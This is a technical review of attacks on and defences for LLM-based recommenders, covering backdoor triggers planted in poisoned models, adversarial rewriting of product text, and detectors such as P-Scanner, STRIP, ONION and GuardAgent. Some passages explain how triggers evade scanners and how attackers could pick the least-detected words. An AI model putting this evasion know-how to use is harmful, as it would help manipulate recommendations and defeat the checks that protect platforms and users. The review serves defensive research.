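Whether chance could explain the fall in H@1 depends on how many individual answers changed. If LLaRA lost 11 correct answers and gained none, the probability of a net change this large by chance would be only about 0.001. If it lost 21 and gained 10 because the pools were shorter, the net loss would be the same, but the probability would rise to about 0.07. Publishing the answer to each request with and without the scanner would show which case applies.

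The other limitation is that Ning and colleagues tried only one trigger of each type, which more requests would not fix. All 122 attacks in a LastFM setting use the same word, so they show how P-Scanner handles "Ethereal" after many different names but provide almost no evidence about other words. "Invoice" might be easier to detect after a band's name, and "Trio" would probably be harder. The range of 15% to 52% reflects differences between datasets and positions, and the range across words could be much wider. An attacker who can query a similar language model would try many words and keep the one the model flags least often.

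In the examples Ning and colleagues print, an underscore joins the trigger to the title, as in "Camera_5v". If the tested titles had the underscore too, a text search for underscores might have found every poisoned item without a language model. The high detection rates for the character and sentence triggers could then partly reflect the underscore. The result for "Ethereal" would be more worrying, because P-Scanner would have missed the word about half the time on LastFM despite an obvious mark next to it. An attacker could use a space instead. Yang and colleagues, who give "Hat_5v" as an example, describe triggers of this kind as explicit and unnatural.

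A better test would scan all 4,606 LastFM names, once unchanged and once with each of 50 different words added, joined by a space. This would take about 235,000 scans of very short texts and would not need a recommender. It would give the FPR for the whole catalogue and a separate detection rate for each word, including the words an attacker would be most likely to choose.

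## Online defences against the same attack and what they cost in queries

Ning and colleagues also tested seven other defences against BadRec, most of them adapted from research on text or image models. P-Scanner had the highest combined score in seventeen of the eighteen LLaRA settings. The exception was LastFM with "Ethereal" at the end of the artist's name, where the defence STRIP scored 0.717 and P-Scanner 0.711, both below the 0.742 for deleting every item. STRIP let through slightly more attacks than P-Scanner (56% against 52%, a gap of about five requests), but LLaRA's H@1 was 52% with STRIP and 45% with P-Scanner.

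| Defence | ASR, character | ASR, word | ASR, sentence | H@1 on clean requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 43–52% |
| Safety instruction | 95–100% | 98–99% | 96–100% | 43–54% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 41–49% |
| Random deletion | 74–85% | 45–81% | 74–87% | 11–27% |
| RPD | 76–100% | 58–100% | 60–100% | 30–48% |
| ONION | 64–98% | 70–94% | 38–76% | 32–46% |
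| STRIP | 46–85% | 56–82% | 37–82% | 41–53% |
| Paraphrasing every title | 2–10% | 43–86% | 13–56% | 23–38% |
| P-Scanner | about 0% | 15–52% | 0–9% | 40–49% |

Each ASR range covers six settings, and each H@1 range covers all eighteen.

### Instructions, second opinions and altered titles

The safety instruction, a sentence in the prompt directing LLaRA to pay attention to perturbations in the item titles, had almost no effect. Ning and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model does not recognise the trigger as a perturbation. The sentence also includes no instructions for handling a perturbation if the model finds one.

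Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts a language model to reason through the recommendation and decide whether it makes sense. It was equally ineffective, which Ning and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of specialist knowledge about recommendation. But more knowledge might not help much, because a recommendation caused by a trigger can still be reasonable. For example, someone who has watched *Titanic*, *Roman Holiday* and *Gone with the Wind* could well enjoy *Braveheart*.

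Random deletion removes three characters from each title to try to break the trigger. In "Braveheart" plus one Malayalam letter, the deletions remove that letter about a quarter of the time, which fits the ASR of 74% to 85%. The sentence trigger is so long that the deletions almost always damage it, yet ASR was still 74% to 87%. LLaRA therefore seems to respond to misspelled versions of the trigger, so an operator who searches the catalogue for a known trigger should also look for near matches. The deletions also badly damage clean titles. ABBA would be left with one letter, and H@1 fell to between 11% and 27%.

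Paraphrasing rewrites every title with a language model. It lowered the character trigger's ASR to between 2% and 10%, probably because rewriting a title usually removes a stray letter. "Ethereal" is an ordinary English word that can survive a rewrite, and its ASR stayed between 43% and 86%. The method greatly reduces accuracy because titles are names. If *Gone with the Wind* becomes "Swept Away by the Breeze" (an invented example), LLaRA has to recommend a film under a name that was not in its training data.

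The H@1 figures for paraphrasing probably understate this loss. On LastFM with the word trigger at the end, LLaRA gave a valid answer to only 81% of clean requests after paraphrasing, possibly because it sometimes wrote the original title, which no longer matched anything in the item pool. The reported H@1 of 31.3% matches 31 correct answers out of 99 valid ones, but no whole number of correct answers out of all 122 requests. Counting every request, H@1 would be about 25%, half of what it was without a defence. The same correction lowers ASR from 43% to 32%. It makes little difference to the other defences, because LLaRA nearly always gave a valid answer with them.

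### ONION: removing words that raise perplexity

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting individual words that make a text less fluent. GPT-2, an early language model, calculates the perplexity of the whole text and then recalculates it with each word left out. The suspicion score of word i is

f_i = p_0 − p_i,

where p_0 is the perplexity of the full text and p_i is the perplexity without word i. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model. Suppose "Braveheart Ethereal" has a perplexity of 3,000 and "Braveheart" alone has 900 (both invented). "Ethereal" then scores 2,100, and ONION deletes it at any threshold below that.

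Qi and colleagues tested ONION on classifiers of film reviews, offensive tweets and news articles. On average, it lowered ASR by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. It often deleted the wrong words. In one test on film reviews with rare-word triggers, only 56% of the words it removed from poisoned texts were triggers. These mistakes did little damage because a negative review usually stays negative after losing one word. Titles are shorter, so a wrong deletion can change which item a title refers to, as when "Arctic Monkeys" becomes "Monkeys".

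Trigger sentences were harder for ONION to detect because, as *RAP* (2021) explains, inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean training data in advance, it deleted only part of the trigger sentence, and the remaining words still planted the backdoor. In the BadRec tests, however, ONION did best against the sentence trigger, probably because Ning and colleagues' version removes the whole item once it finds a suspicious word. A longer trigger gives it more chances to find one.

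Ning and colleagues describe ONION in two ways. Their appendix describes it as a perplexity test, while their discussion of the results says it deletes or alters an item and observes the effect on the recommender. These approaches need very different numbers of queries. *WeDef* (2022) treats them as separate methods. In its account, ONION scores words from the text alone, while "remove-and-compare" queries the poisoned model before and after removing a suspicious word. The original ONION paper also uses perplexity, but its method deletes words and keeps the rest of the text. The threshold of 150 doesn't show which version Ning and colleagues ran, because they used the same number for RPD, which compares recommendations.

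Other triggers evade ONION. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested it against several backdoor attacks on news classification. After ONION was applied, one attack, CBA, succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, but two others, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

### RPD: paraphrasing one title and comparing the answers

RPD paraphrases an item's title and queries the recommender again. If the recommendation changes a lot, the original title probably contained a trigger that the paraphrase destroyed. Ning and colleagues took the idea from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021), which looks for changes in the meaning of a model's output. That paper recommends the method for tasks such as translation, where each input has a corresponding output. Slightly rewording a sentence should hardly change the meaning of its translation,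 so a large change is suspicious.

The same reasoning is weaker for recommendations. If *Braveheart* and *Waterloo Bridge* are nearly tied for a user, rewording either title could reverse their order even without a trigger. Like paraphrasing, RPD also fails when the rewrite keeps "Ethereal", because the backdoor stays active and the recommendation does not change. On the film data with "Ethereal" at a random position, paraphrasing every title left an ASR of 85%, and RPD stopped no attacks.

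The character trigger needs a different explanation. Paraphrasing breaks it at least 90% of the time, so the recommendation should usually change and RPD should flag most of the poisoned items. But the trigger's ASR was still 76% to 100%, so RPD's comparison of the recommendations must have missed most of the changes, perhaps because of the threshold.

### STRIP: changing the user's history

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which began as a defence for image classifiers, blends each incoming image with many others and checks how the classifier's predictions vary. A handwritten 8 blended with a 3 or a 5 might look like several different digits. But if the image contains a trigger that always makes the model predict 7, the prediction stays 7 whatever the defender blends in.

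They measured this with entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one answer and high when it spreads the probability over many. For N altered copies, STRIP calculates

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n. A low H suggests a trigger. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the procedure to other kinds of input.

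For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing some words at random, but *RAP* points out that this can replace the trigger itself. The recommender version avoids this problem because it alters the user's history and leaves the titles in the item pool unchanged. In the film example, the defender might replace *Titanic* and *Roman Holiday* with two horror films. If LLaRA still chooses "Braveheart Ethereal" with near certainty after ten such changes, the user's taste is probably not the reason.

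STRIP left an ASR of 37% to 85% against BadRec, although in principle it should work extremely well because BadRec's trigger succeeds with almost every user. The threshold may again be responsible. Ning and colleagues set it to 0.4. If they used the formula above, the entropy of a choice between two items falls below 0.4 only when one of them has a probability of at least 92%. If LLaRA gave the poisoned item a probability of 80% and chose it every time, the attack would count as successful, but the entropy would be 0.72 and STRIP would treat the item as clean.

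### Thresholds set by hand

Ning and colleagues acknowledge that ONION and RPD were unstable because they depend on manually set thresholds. For example, with the character trigger at the end in both datasets, ONION lowered H@1 by only one point on the film data and left an ASR of 93%. On Steam, it lowered H@1 by 11 points, from 44% to 32%, and left an ASR of 74%. The same threshold seems to have flagged few film titles but many game titles, whether clean or poisoned.

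Both original papers used more carefully chosen thresholds. Qi and colleagues used a validation set to find the lowest threshold that preserved accuracy on clean text. Gao and colleagues decided what share of clean inputs they would accept rejecting, such as 1%, and set the threshold at the matching percentile of entropies measured on clean inputs. At the 1% setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger and no triggered images in the other two datasets. Neither procedure requires knowledge of the trigger, so a platform could use either one with a sample of titles or requests it trusts.

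The BadRec comparison is somewhat unfair to STRIP, ONION and RPD, because they used one fixed value for every dataset while P-Scanner was trained extensively on synthetic triggers. Calibration would probably help STRIP most, because the attack has exactly the property STRIP is designed to detect. ONION has less room to improve, since band names and game titles often have high perplexity even without a trigger.

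### Offline and query-free are different properties

P-Scanner works offline and does not query the recommender. These are separate advantages, and other defences in the comparison could have both. ONION in its original form needs only the text and GPT-2. An operator could run it on the stored catalogue overnight and save the result for each title, so user requests would need no extra processing. Paraphrasing and random deletion also need only the text. The platform could show users the original title and give the paraphrase only to the recommender.

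Preparing the paraphrases in advance would remove the delay but not the loss of accuracy. Training LLaRA on paraphrased titles might recover some of that accuracy, because the names in the prompt would then match those in its training data. Ning and colleagues used the paraphraser only to defend a model already trained on the original titles.

An offline check can also query the recommender. Before launch, an operator could place each item in ten trial pools of twenty items, with unrelated user histories, and count how often the recommender chooses it. An ordinary item should be chosen about once in twenty trials, while an item with a working trigger would be chosen nearly every time. This would keep STRIP's main advantage without making users wait. But the operator would have to repeat the check for the whole catalogue after every retraining, because the results depend on the model as well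 as the titles.

Some online defences need no extra queries. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors a language model's confidence while it writes its normal answer. It flags the answer if the model gives a probability above 0.99 to more than ten tokens in a row, because a backdoored model tends to reproduce the attacker's chosen text with unusual certainty. On one model, this detected 97% to 99% of attacks on average, depending on the dataset, with average false positive rates between 2% and 8%.

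ConfGuard would need changes before it could protect a recommender. Many titles are shorter than ten tokens, so a poisoned answer might end before the check could flag it. The model also copies titles from its prompt, so once it has written "Waterloo", it can give "Bridge" a probability close to 1 whether or not the catalogue is poisoned. The useful evidence is probably in the first few tokens, where the model chooses between items.

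### Counting the extra calls

Ning and colleagues report the average time and number of queries for each defence and conclude that P-Scanner barely slows the recommender. The time each extra query adds depends on the system. In a test on road signs, Gao and colleagues found that ten altered images were enough to separate clean from triggered inputs. Checking them added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 taken by the original prediction, making the total about 2.3 times as long. Ten predictions took little longer than one because the hardware processed them together.

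Language models are slower. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a response took 5.42 seconds with no defence, 5.44 with ConfGuard and 10.94 with ONION. After using ONION to delete suspicious words, they ran the model again to see whether the malicious output disappeared, and this second run probably accounts for much of the extra time.

As an illustration, a large platform might have a catalogue of one million items, 1% of which change each day, and serve ten million requests a day with 20 candidates each. A scanner makes one million calls to read the whole catalogue once, and then reads 10,000 new or changed titles a day. A defence that makes one extra recommender query per candidate adds 10,000,000 × 20 = 200 million queries a day.

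| Check | Extra calls per request | Extra calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue scan, after the first million calls | 0 | 10,000 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny, one call per answer | 1 | 10 million |
| STRIP with 10 altered histories | 10 | 100 million |
| RPD on every candidate | 20 | 200 million |
| STRIP with 100 altered histories | 100 | 1 billion |

Running RPD on every candidate takes 20,000 times as many calls per day as the scan. Even if the operator rescanned the entire catalogue every night, RPD would still take 200 times as many. The difference in computation is probably larger still, because a scanner call processes one short title, while a recommender query contains the user's history and twenty titles. A scanner built on a much larger model than the recommender would narrow the gap.

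The ratio depends mainly on how many requests the platform receives for each item that changes. A specialist marketplace with the same catalogue but 1,000 requests a day would need 20,000 queries for RPD and still 10,000 for the scan. The recommender's design also affects how much RPD adds to the normal workload. LLaRA selects from the whole pool in one query, so 20 extra queries multiply its query count by 21. TALLRec evaluates one candidate at a time and already needs 20 queries per request, so one more for each candidate only doubles the count.

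An operator could also run the online checks with fewer queries. An attack succeeds only if the recommender chooses the poisoned item, so RPD could test only the chosen item, which would reduce 200 million queries a day to 10 million. Testing a 1% sample of those choices would take 100,000 queries a day. Some manipulated recommendations would get through before the first detection, but a poisoned item that appears in many pools would soon be sampled.

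### Evidence that the title does not contain

The extra queries are useful because they test what the recommender does. When the trigger is the word "Meridian" in "Iron Harbour: Meridian", P-Scanner and ONION examine only the title, which looks normal. STRIP doesn't need to identify the trigger, because it can detect that the recommender chooses this game for fans of puzzles, football and horror alike. The same applies to any other trigger that works for all users.

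This evidence can be misleading when an item is popular with almost everyone. If the pool contains one famous game and nineteen obscure ones, the recommender may choose the famous game whatever the user's history, and STRIP could flag it. Calibrating the threshold on real requests would limit these false alarms, but the remaining ones would tend to affect the items users want most.

An attacker can also design a backdoor whose trigger works only on some inputs. Gao and colleagues trained an image classifier to respond to a trigger in images from seven of its ten classes. The attack succeeded on 98% of images from those classes but on only 12% to 20% of images from two others. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of backdoor when the defender has no triggered examples. A comparable backdoor in a recommender might promote a game only to users who have played strategy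 games. When STRIP replaces the strategy games in a user's history, the backdoor stops working and the recommendation changes, as it would for a clean item.

STRIP also has difficulty detecting persuasive rewriting, because the rewriting doesn't put an item at the top every time. After the synonym swaps that Zhang and colleagues tested, a sporting-goods item was still missing from the top 50 for nearly 99% of users, so its ranking still depended heavily on the user's history.

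## RewriteDetection: finding fluent promotional text that contains no trigger

P-Scanner and ONION look for words that don't fit the surrounding text. A description rewritten entirely by a language model may contain no such words, because all of its text has the same source.

*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) describes a small language model trained to write descriptions that read naturally and rank highly. With one recommender for Amazon books, the rewrites improved the target items' average rank from about 542 to 366. Five people then each judged 20 sets containing the original description, a rewrite and text from GPT-2, and chose the most realistic version in each set. They chose the rewrite 32 times and the GPT-2 text 9 times, which would leave 59 of the 100 choices for the original. The judges therefore chose a machine-written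 description about four times in ten even with the genuine one in front of them, and a scanner usually has no original for comparison.

Fluency alone does not reliably promote an item. When Oh and colleagues simply had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions, the average rank worsened from 542 to 579 with the same recommender but improved from 552 to 523 with another. An attacker also needs to know what kind of text the recommender ranks highly.

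### TextSimu: imitating popular items

*ID-Free Not Risk-Free* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced TextSimu, an attack in which a language model rewrites the target item's description in the vocabulary and style of similar items that already sell well. Several copies of the model, each with a different sales persona, write versions and revise them using feedback from the recommender.

In the paper's example, a three-pack of Suave lavender soap imitates a popular French soap that its seller describes as artisanal and "quad-milled". After several rounds, the Suave description also presents the soap as artisanal, handcrafted and quad-milled, none of which was in the original. Every sentence would be normal in a soap listing, but the new claims are probably false, and a coherence check can't detect that. Comparing the new description with the Suave seller's previous one would at least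 show that the claims are new.

The recommenders in these tests are "ID-free", meaning they represent items only by their text. A language model turns each description into an embedding, and the system recommends the items whose embeddings best match the user's, whereas LLaRA writes out an answer. TextSimu put target items in the top 50 for between 0.9% and 7.4% of users, depending on the dataset and recommender, while TextFooler's synonym swaps never exceeded 0.2%. The comparison omits figures for unaltered descriptions, but Wang and colleagues chose unpopular targets that the recommenders would rarely have suggested otherwise.

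### Regenerating half of the description

RewriteDetection, the defence in the same paper, combines a test for machine-written text with a test for promotional effect. It splits a description into two parts and has a language model continue the first part several times. These continuations should resemble the original second part more closely if a language model wrote the description than if a person did, because language models tend to continue a given text in similar ways.

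The method measures this resemblance with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. For K new versions, the score is

S_A = (1/K) Σₖ Σₙ |grams(ŷₖ, n) ∩ grams(y, n)| / |grams(y, n)|,

where y is the real second part, ŷₖ is the k-th new version, and grams(y, n) is the set of n-grams in y. Suppose the real text is "a rich lather that leaves your skin soft", which contains six three-word sequences. One new version is "a rich lather that cleanses your skin gently". It shares two of the six, "a rich lather" and "rich lather that", and scores 0.33. If a second version shares none, the average is 0.17.

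The promotional test puts each new version in place of the real text and counts how often the recommender suggests the item:

S_R = (1/K) Σₖ |rec(y) − rec(ŷₖ)| / R.

Here rec is the number of times the recommender suggests the item, and R is the total number of recommendations across all items. A large difference means the item's exposure depends heavily on the exact wording, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of manipulation. The final score is S = S_A + βS_R, where β sets the weight of the second test. RewriteDetection flags the item if S exceeds 0.1, the threshold Wang and colleagues chose.

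S_R uses the absolute difference, so an honest seller's score also rises if the seller's description is dull and the language model's version attracts more recommendations. Counting only the cases in which the real text does better would avoid this.

It is also unclear how much the promotional test contributes. The Beauty dataset has 13,952 users, so 50 recommendations each would make R about 698,000. An item that appears in the lists of 7.4% of users accounts for about 1,035 of those recommendations. Even if the new versions reduced that number to zero, S_R would be only 0.0015, and β would have to be about 67 for this test alone to flag the item. If R instead means the number of lists, S_R would be 0.074. The paper gives no value for β and no results for either test alone.

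### Querying the recommender

RewriteDetection queries a recommender because S_R requires recommendation counts before and after each rewrite. An operator could run it before launch or on a copy of the system, but it isn't an offline scan in the same sense as P-Scanner.

The queries take fairly little compute for the recommenders that Wang and colleagues tested. A new description needs one new embedding, which the system can compare with every user's embedding in bulk. LLaRA, by contrast, would have to generate a separate answer for each user and each version. The largest dataset, Office, has 202,514 items, so testing ten versions of each on 1,000 sampled users would take about two billion queries. Dropping S_R would remove these queries, but the scanner would then test only whether a machine wrote the text.

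The method also needs a description long enough to split in two. A title such as "Braveheart" has no second half to predict, so RewriteDetection can't replace P-Scanner for recommenders that use only item titles.

### High detection rates and an unreported false positive rate

Wang and colleagues tested RewriteDetection on TextSimu rewrites from the Amazon Beauty, Instrument and Office datasets. They compared it with two language models, Gemma-2B and ChatGLM2-6B, which classified the descriptions directly, with and without fine-tuning.

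| Method | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models without fine-tuning | 65–70% | 63–68% |
| Language models with fine-tuning | 84–90% | 85–89% |
| RewriteDetection | 93–95% | 93–96% |

RewriteDetection did best on all three datasets without using the attacker's model. It generated the new versions with Gemma-2B, while the attack used GPT-4o mini by default. The paper's F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, contain small errors. F1 cannot be higher than the average of the two, but on each dataset at least one method's is, by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

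The paper doesn't report the FPR. If half of the test descriptions were manipulated, it follows from

FPR = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision.

For Beauty, this gives 0.925 × 0.052 / 0.948, or about 5%. The result is also about 5% for Office and about 7% for Instrument. An even split is likely, because Wang and colleagues describe 50% as the result of random guessing. At a rate of 5%, scanning the whole Office catalogue would flag more than 10,000 honest items.

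Even this estimate applies only to descriptions like the clean ones in the test. Those come from a collection of Amazon data released in 2018, so people almost certainly wrote them, whereas a language model wrote all the manipulated ones. A detector that only recognised machine-written text could therefore have achieved a perfect score. The test has no honest descriptions written by a language model, but they would be easy to add. GPT-4o mini could rewrite a few thousand genuine listings with instructions to correct the grammar and add no claims. The share that RewriteDetection flagged would be its FPR for honest sellers who use such tools.

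### Honest sellers who use language models

A seller may use a chatbot to translate a listing, correct its spelling or turn a list of features into sentences. None of this is manipulation, so machine authorship is weak evidence against a seller, however accurately a detector identifies it.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) provides the most direct measurement on product text, using the commercial detector Pangram on listings from the online marketplace Etsy. Pangram classified none of 2,295 listings from before ChatGPT as mostly AI-written, and fewer than 4% of 2,256 later ones. The result for the earlier listings is encouraging, because any flag on them would almost certainly have been a false alarm. If they were a simple random sample, the true false positive rate would probably be below 0.13%. The later figure suggests that mostly machine-written listings were still uncommon on Etsy,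 but it leaves out listings that Pangram missed or that a seller wrote and a model only polished. Etsy is also known for handmade goods and may not be typical of other shops.

Honest machine-written listings can greatly outnumber manipulated ones even when they make up a small share of the catalogue. Suppose that in a catalogue of 100,000 listings, honest sellers used a language model to write 4,000 and attackers used one to write 100. A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag all 4,100, but only 2.4% of those would be manipulated.

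Requiring two detectors to agree would wrongly flag fewer sellers who wrote their own text, but it wouldn't protect honest sellers who used ChatGPT. Both detectors could correctly identify that text as machine-written, and the operator would still remove an honest listing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022 and treated every flag as a mistake. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages (0.3%), close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. However, these were general web pages, and the study's comparison by length started at 500 characters, far longer than most product titles.

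Other detectors do less well. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested ten on 300 human-written and 300 AI-generated texts. Most reached an accuracy of 70% to 88%, with false positive rates of 1% to 8%, after the researchers tuned each detector's threshold to maximize accuracy. The threshold can greatly change the false positive rate. In *Who Writes What* (2025), the detector GLTR wrongly flagged 99.3% of human-written texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. RewriteDetection's threshold of 0.1 worked on three sets of Amazon descriptions, but there is little reason to expect it to suit film synopses or hotel listings. Standard phrases such as "ships within two business days" would raise S_A even if a person wrote them.

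The promotional test can't reliably identify honest sellers either, because they also rewrite listings to get more customers. If a seller adds that a soap is unscented and the recommender starts suggesting it to people with sensitive skin, the item's exposure has changed for a good reason. The Suave rewrite is objectionable because it seems to claim a manufacturing process the soap never went through. A platform could require evidence for such a claim, or check it against the manufacturer's product information, regardless of who wrote it. Yang and colleagues' GuardAgent instead uses a language model to judge whether a title promotes an item unfairly.

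### Smaller edits, altered images and fake users

Later attacks leave less machine-written text for a scanner to detect. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues instructed a language model to change about 10% of the words in film descriptions, leaving most of the original wording in place. They targeted recommenders that retrieve candidates by their text and then have a language model rank them. Their combined edits moved obscure films up from an average position of 7.0 to 4.7 with one retrieval model, but down from 5.3 to 7.5 with another.

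Some recommenders also use pictures. In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) made coordinated changes to images and text in material from 0.1% of users, such as reviews. On a clothing dataset, this put the target item in the top 20 for 72% to 73% of other users, and two text-cleaning defences reduced this only to 64% to 71%. A text scanner would cover the few changed words but not the altered images, and a scanner that read only the sellers' listings would miss the reviews too.

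*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* argues that users or moderators could easily detect rewrites like TextSimu's because they distort what an item is. The paper's attack, which also relies on fake users, therefore keeps the new title close to the old one. In its example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz", an edit an honest seller might well make.

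## GuardAgent: a detector that revises its rules after mistakes

GuardAgent judges item text by a list of written rules, which a language model revises after the detector makes mistakes. By contrast, P-Scanner stops changing once its training ends, and RewriteDetection applies one formula to every description. Yang and colleagues designed GuardAgent to catch sellers who edit their own items' text to win more recommendations, which they can do without a backdoor.

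### Learning from pairs of titles

GuardAgent starts with a few rules that a language model writes from a description of the attacker's goal. These rules cover tricks such as odd spellings, exaggerated claims and false urgency. Then, during a phase called adaptation, GuardAgent reads pairs of titles. Each pair contains an item's real title and a manipulated version, and GuardAgent has to pick the manipulated one.

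One of the paper's examples is an electric guitar kit from Best Choice Products. The table shows part of the kit's title after each of the study's six attacks, all of which Zhang and colleagues had used before.

| Attack | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41in Full Size Beginner Electric Guitar |
| DeepWordBug | Adds typos | 41in Full SCze Bginner Electric Guitar |
| PuncAttack | Adds punctuation | 41in Full Si-ze Beginn-er Electric Guitar |
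| TextFooler | Swaps in near-synonyms | 41in Full Waist Beginning Electric Guitar |
| BertAttack | Swaps in words that suit the context | 41in Full gauge and Electric Guitar |
| Word insertion | Adds praise or emphasis at the end | An exclamation mark after the last word |
| ChatGPT rewrite | Rewrites the whole title | Top-notch 41in Full Size Electric Guitar |

Suppose GuardAgent compares the real title with the TextFooler version and wrongly flags the real one as poisoned because "Best Choice" looks like a boast. Each pair contains one real and one poisoned title, so every wrong pick is both a false alarm and a missed attack. GuardAgent stores the pair and its explanation for the choice.

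After three mistakes, GPT-5 receives all three pairs, the explanations and the current rules. It looks for wording in each real title that caused the false alarm, and for signs of manipulation that the detector overlooked in the altered one. It then looks for patterns across the three pairs and revises the rules. Its instructions are to narrow or refine existing rules before adding new ones. For the guitar, it might revise the rules to ignore superlatives in a brand name and flag an unusual word after a measurement.

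To save money, Yang and colleagues used the older GPT-3.5 to pick the titles during adaptation and GPT-5 to revise the rules and make the final decisions. The rules therefore correct GPT-3.5's mistakes. GPT-5 might never have mistaken a brand name for a boast, and it might make other mistakes that adaptation did not reveal. Yang and colleagues assume that what works for the weaker model also works for the stronger one.

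### Checking a single title

At detection time there is no second title for comparison. GPT-5 receives one title, the revised rules and the three most similar labelled examples from adaptation. To find them, a small language model turns every title into an embedding e, and GuardAgent calculates

similarity(x, xⱼ) = e(x) · e(xⱼ) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(xⱼ)‖),

where x is the new title and xⱼ is a stored one. The value is close to 1 when two titles have similar meanings.

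If the "Full Waist" title is new to GuardAgent, the three examples will probably be other guitar kits, some labelled as manipulated and some as clean. GPT-5 identifies the rules the examples illustrate, checks the new title against them, and answers "yes" or "no" with an explanation. An operator who learns from the explanation that "Waist" was the problem can change it back to "Size" and keep the listing. P-Scanner gives no explanation, so the operator wouldn't know which word to correct.

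During adaptation, one title in each pair is always manipulated, so choosing the odder one is enough. A rule that works well on pairs could flag many unmanipulated titles when GPT-5 applies it to one title at a time.

### Results on Amazon and Yelp

Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on 10,620 musical instruments from Amazon and 1,318 businesses from Yelp. They attacked a random tenth of the Amazon items and all the Yelp businesses, and kept only the altered titles that had increased the item's recommendations. They used 70% of the data for adaptation and 30% for testing, with equal numbers from each attack.

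| Method | Amazon: detection rate | Amazon: FPR | Yelp: detection rate | Yelp: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Instruction only (zero-shot) | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Initial rules, never revised | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Three random examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| Three similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
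| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent had the highest detection rate on both datasets, but it still missed about one in eight altered Amazon titles and almost one in three altered Yelp names. Every method with a lower false positive rate missed far more attacks.

The zero-shot model, apparently also GPT-5, received only an instruction to find malicious titles. It rarely flagged a clean title but missed most of the altered ones. Adding three randomly chosen labelled examples more than doubled its detection rate on Amazon and tripled it on Yelp. GPT-5 therefore seems able to detect many of the changes, but without examples it doesn't classify them as manipulation, probably because a missing letter in a shop listing is usually just a typo.

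Yang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the labelled titles. On Yelp it caught 64% of the altered names, only four percentage points fewer than GuardAgent. An operator who could tolerate a false positive rate of 4% might reasonably prefer RoBERTa because it needs little compute.

The paper doesn't give the number of test titles, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The precision of 97% on Amazon and 99% on Yelp depends on half the test titles being manipulated, and it would be much lower in a catalogue where few are.

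The choice of titles also limits the results. Yang and colleagues left out items whose text was too short to alter without changing its meaning. The clean test titles are the originals of the altered ones, so they exclude these items too. The 3% FPR may therefore not apply to short titles such as *Braveheart*.

The test titles, which the paper describes as unseen, were new to GuardAgent but came from the same six attacks as the titles it learned from. Holding out each attack in turn, adapting GuardAgent to the other five and testing it on the one held out, would better show how it handles a new attack.

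### Why replaced words are the hardest to detect

GuardAgent did worst on TextFooler and BertAttack, which replace whole words. Yang and colleagues chart the results for each type of attack without giving exact values, but a range can be worked out from the overall detection rates of 88% on Amazon and 68% on Yelp. These two attacks account for a third of the altered titles. If GuardAgent caught all the others, its detection rate on these two would be 1 − 3 × 0.12 = 64% on Amazon and 1 − 3 × 0.32 = 4% on Yelp. If it missed some of the others, its rates on these two would be higher, though still below the overall rates.

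Replaced words are harder to detect than typos, which are visible without any knowledge of the item, because a replaced word may be correct English and suit the product. For example, "waist" is the name for the narrow middle of a guitar's body, so detecting the replacement requires knowing that guitar sellers write "Full Size". Product titles follow such conventions, but business names have almost none, so a café could plausibly be called almost anything.

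Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked GPT-3.5 to correct errors in manipulated titles. For sporting goods, the corrections lowered the exposure of titles with DeepWordBug's typos, such as "Bginner", from 1.49% to 0.35%, close to the 0.28% for clean titles. The exposure of titles with TextFooler's replacements hardly changed, from 1.55% to 1.51%, because the replacements are real words and left little to correct.

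The weakness matters because TextFooler, which replaces words, gained more exposure than the other five attacks on all three of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. GuardAgent's test gives all six attacks equal weight, but a seller who had compared them would probably choose TextFooler. The detection rate against real sellers could therefore be lower than the rate in the table.

### Why perplexity fails on product titles

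The perplexity threshold flagged about as many clean titles as altered ones, so it was hardly better than flagging titles at random. Yang and colleagues had set it so that fewer than 1% of clean titles would exceed it. But clean product titles often have high perplexity, partly because of abbreviations such as "w/Case", so the threshold has to be high, and a title with two typos usually stays below it.

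In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, clean titles had an average perplexity of about 610 for beauty products and 4,060 for toys. DeepWordBug's typos raised the average for beauty products to 2,260, still far below that of clean toy titles. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging clean toy titles would miss most of the altered beauty titles.

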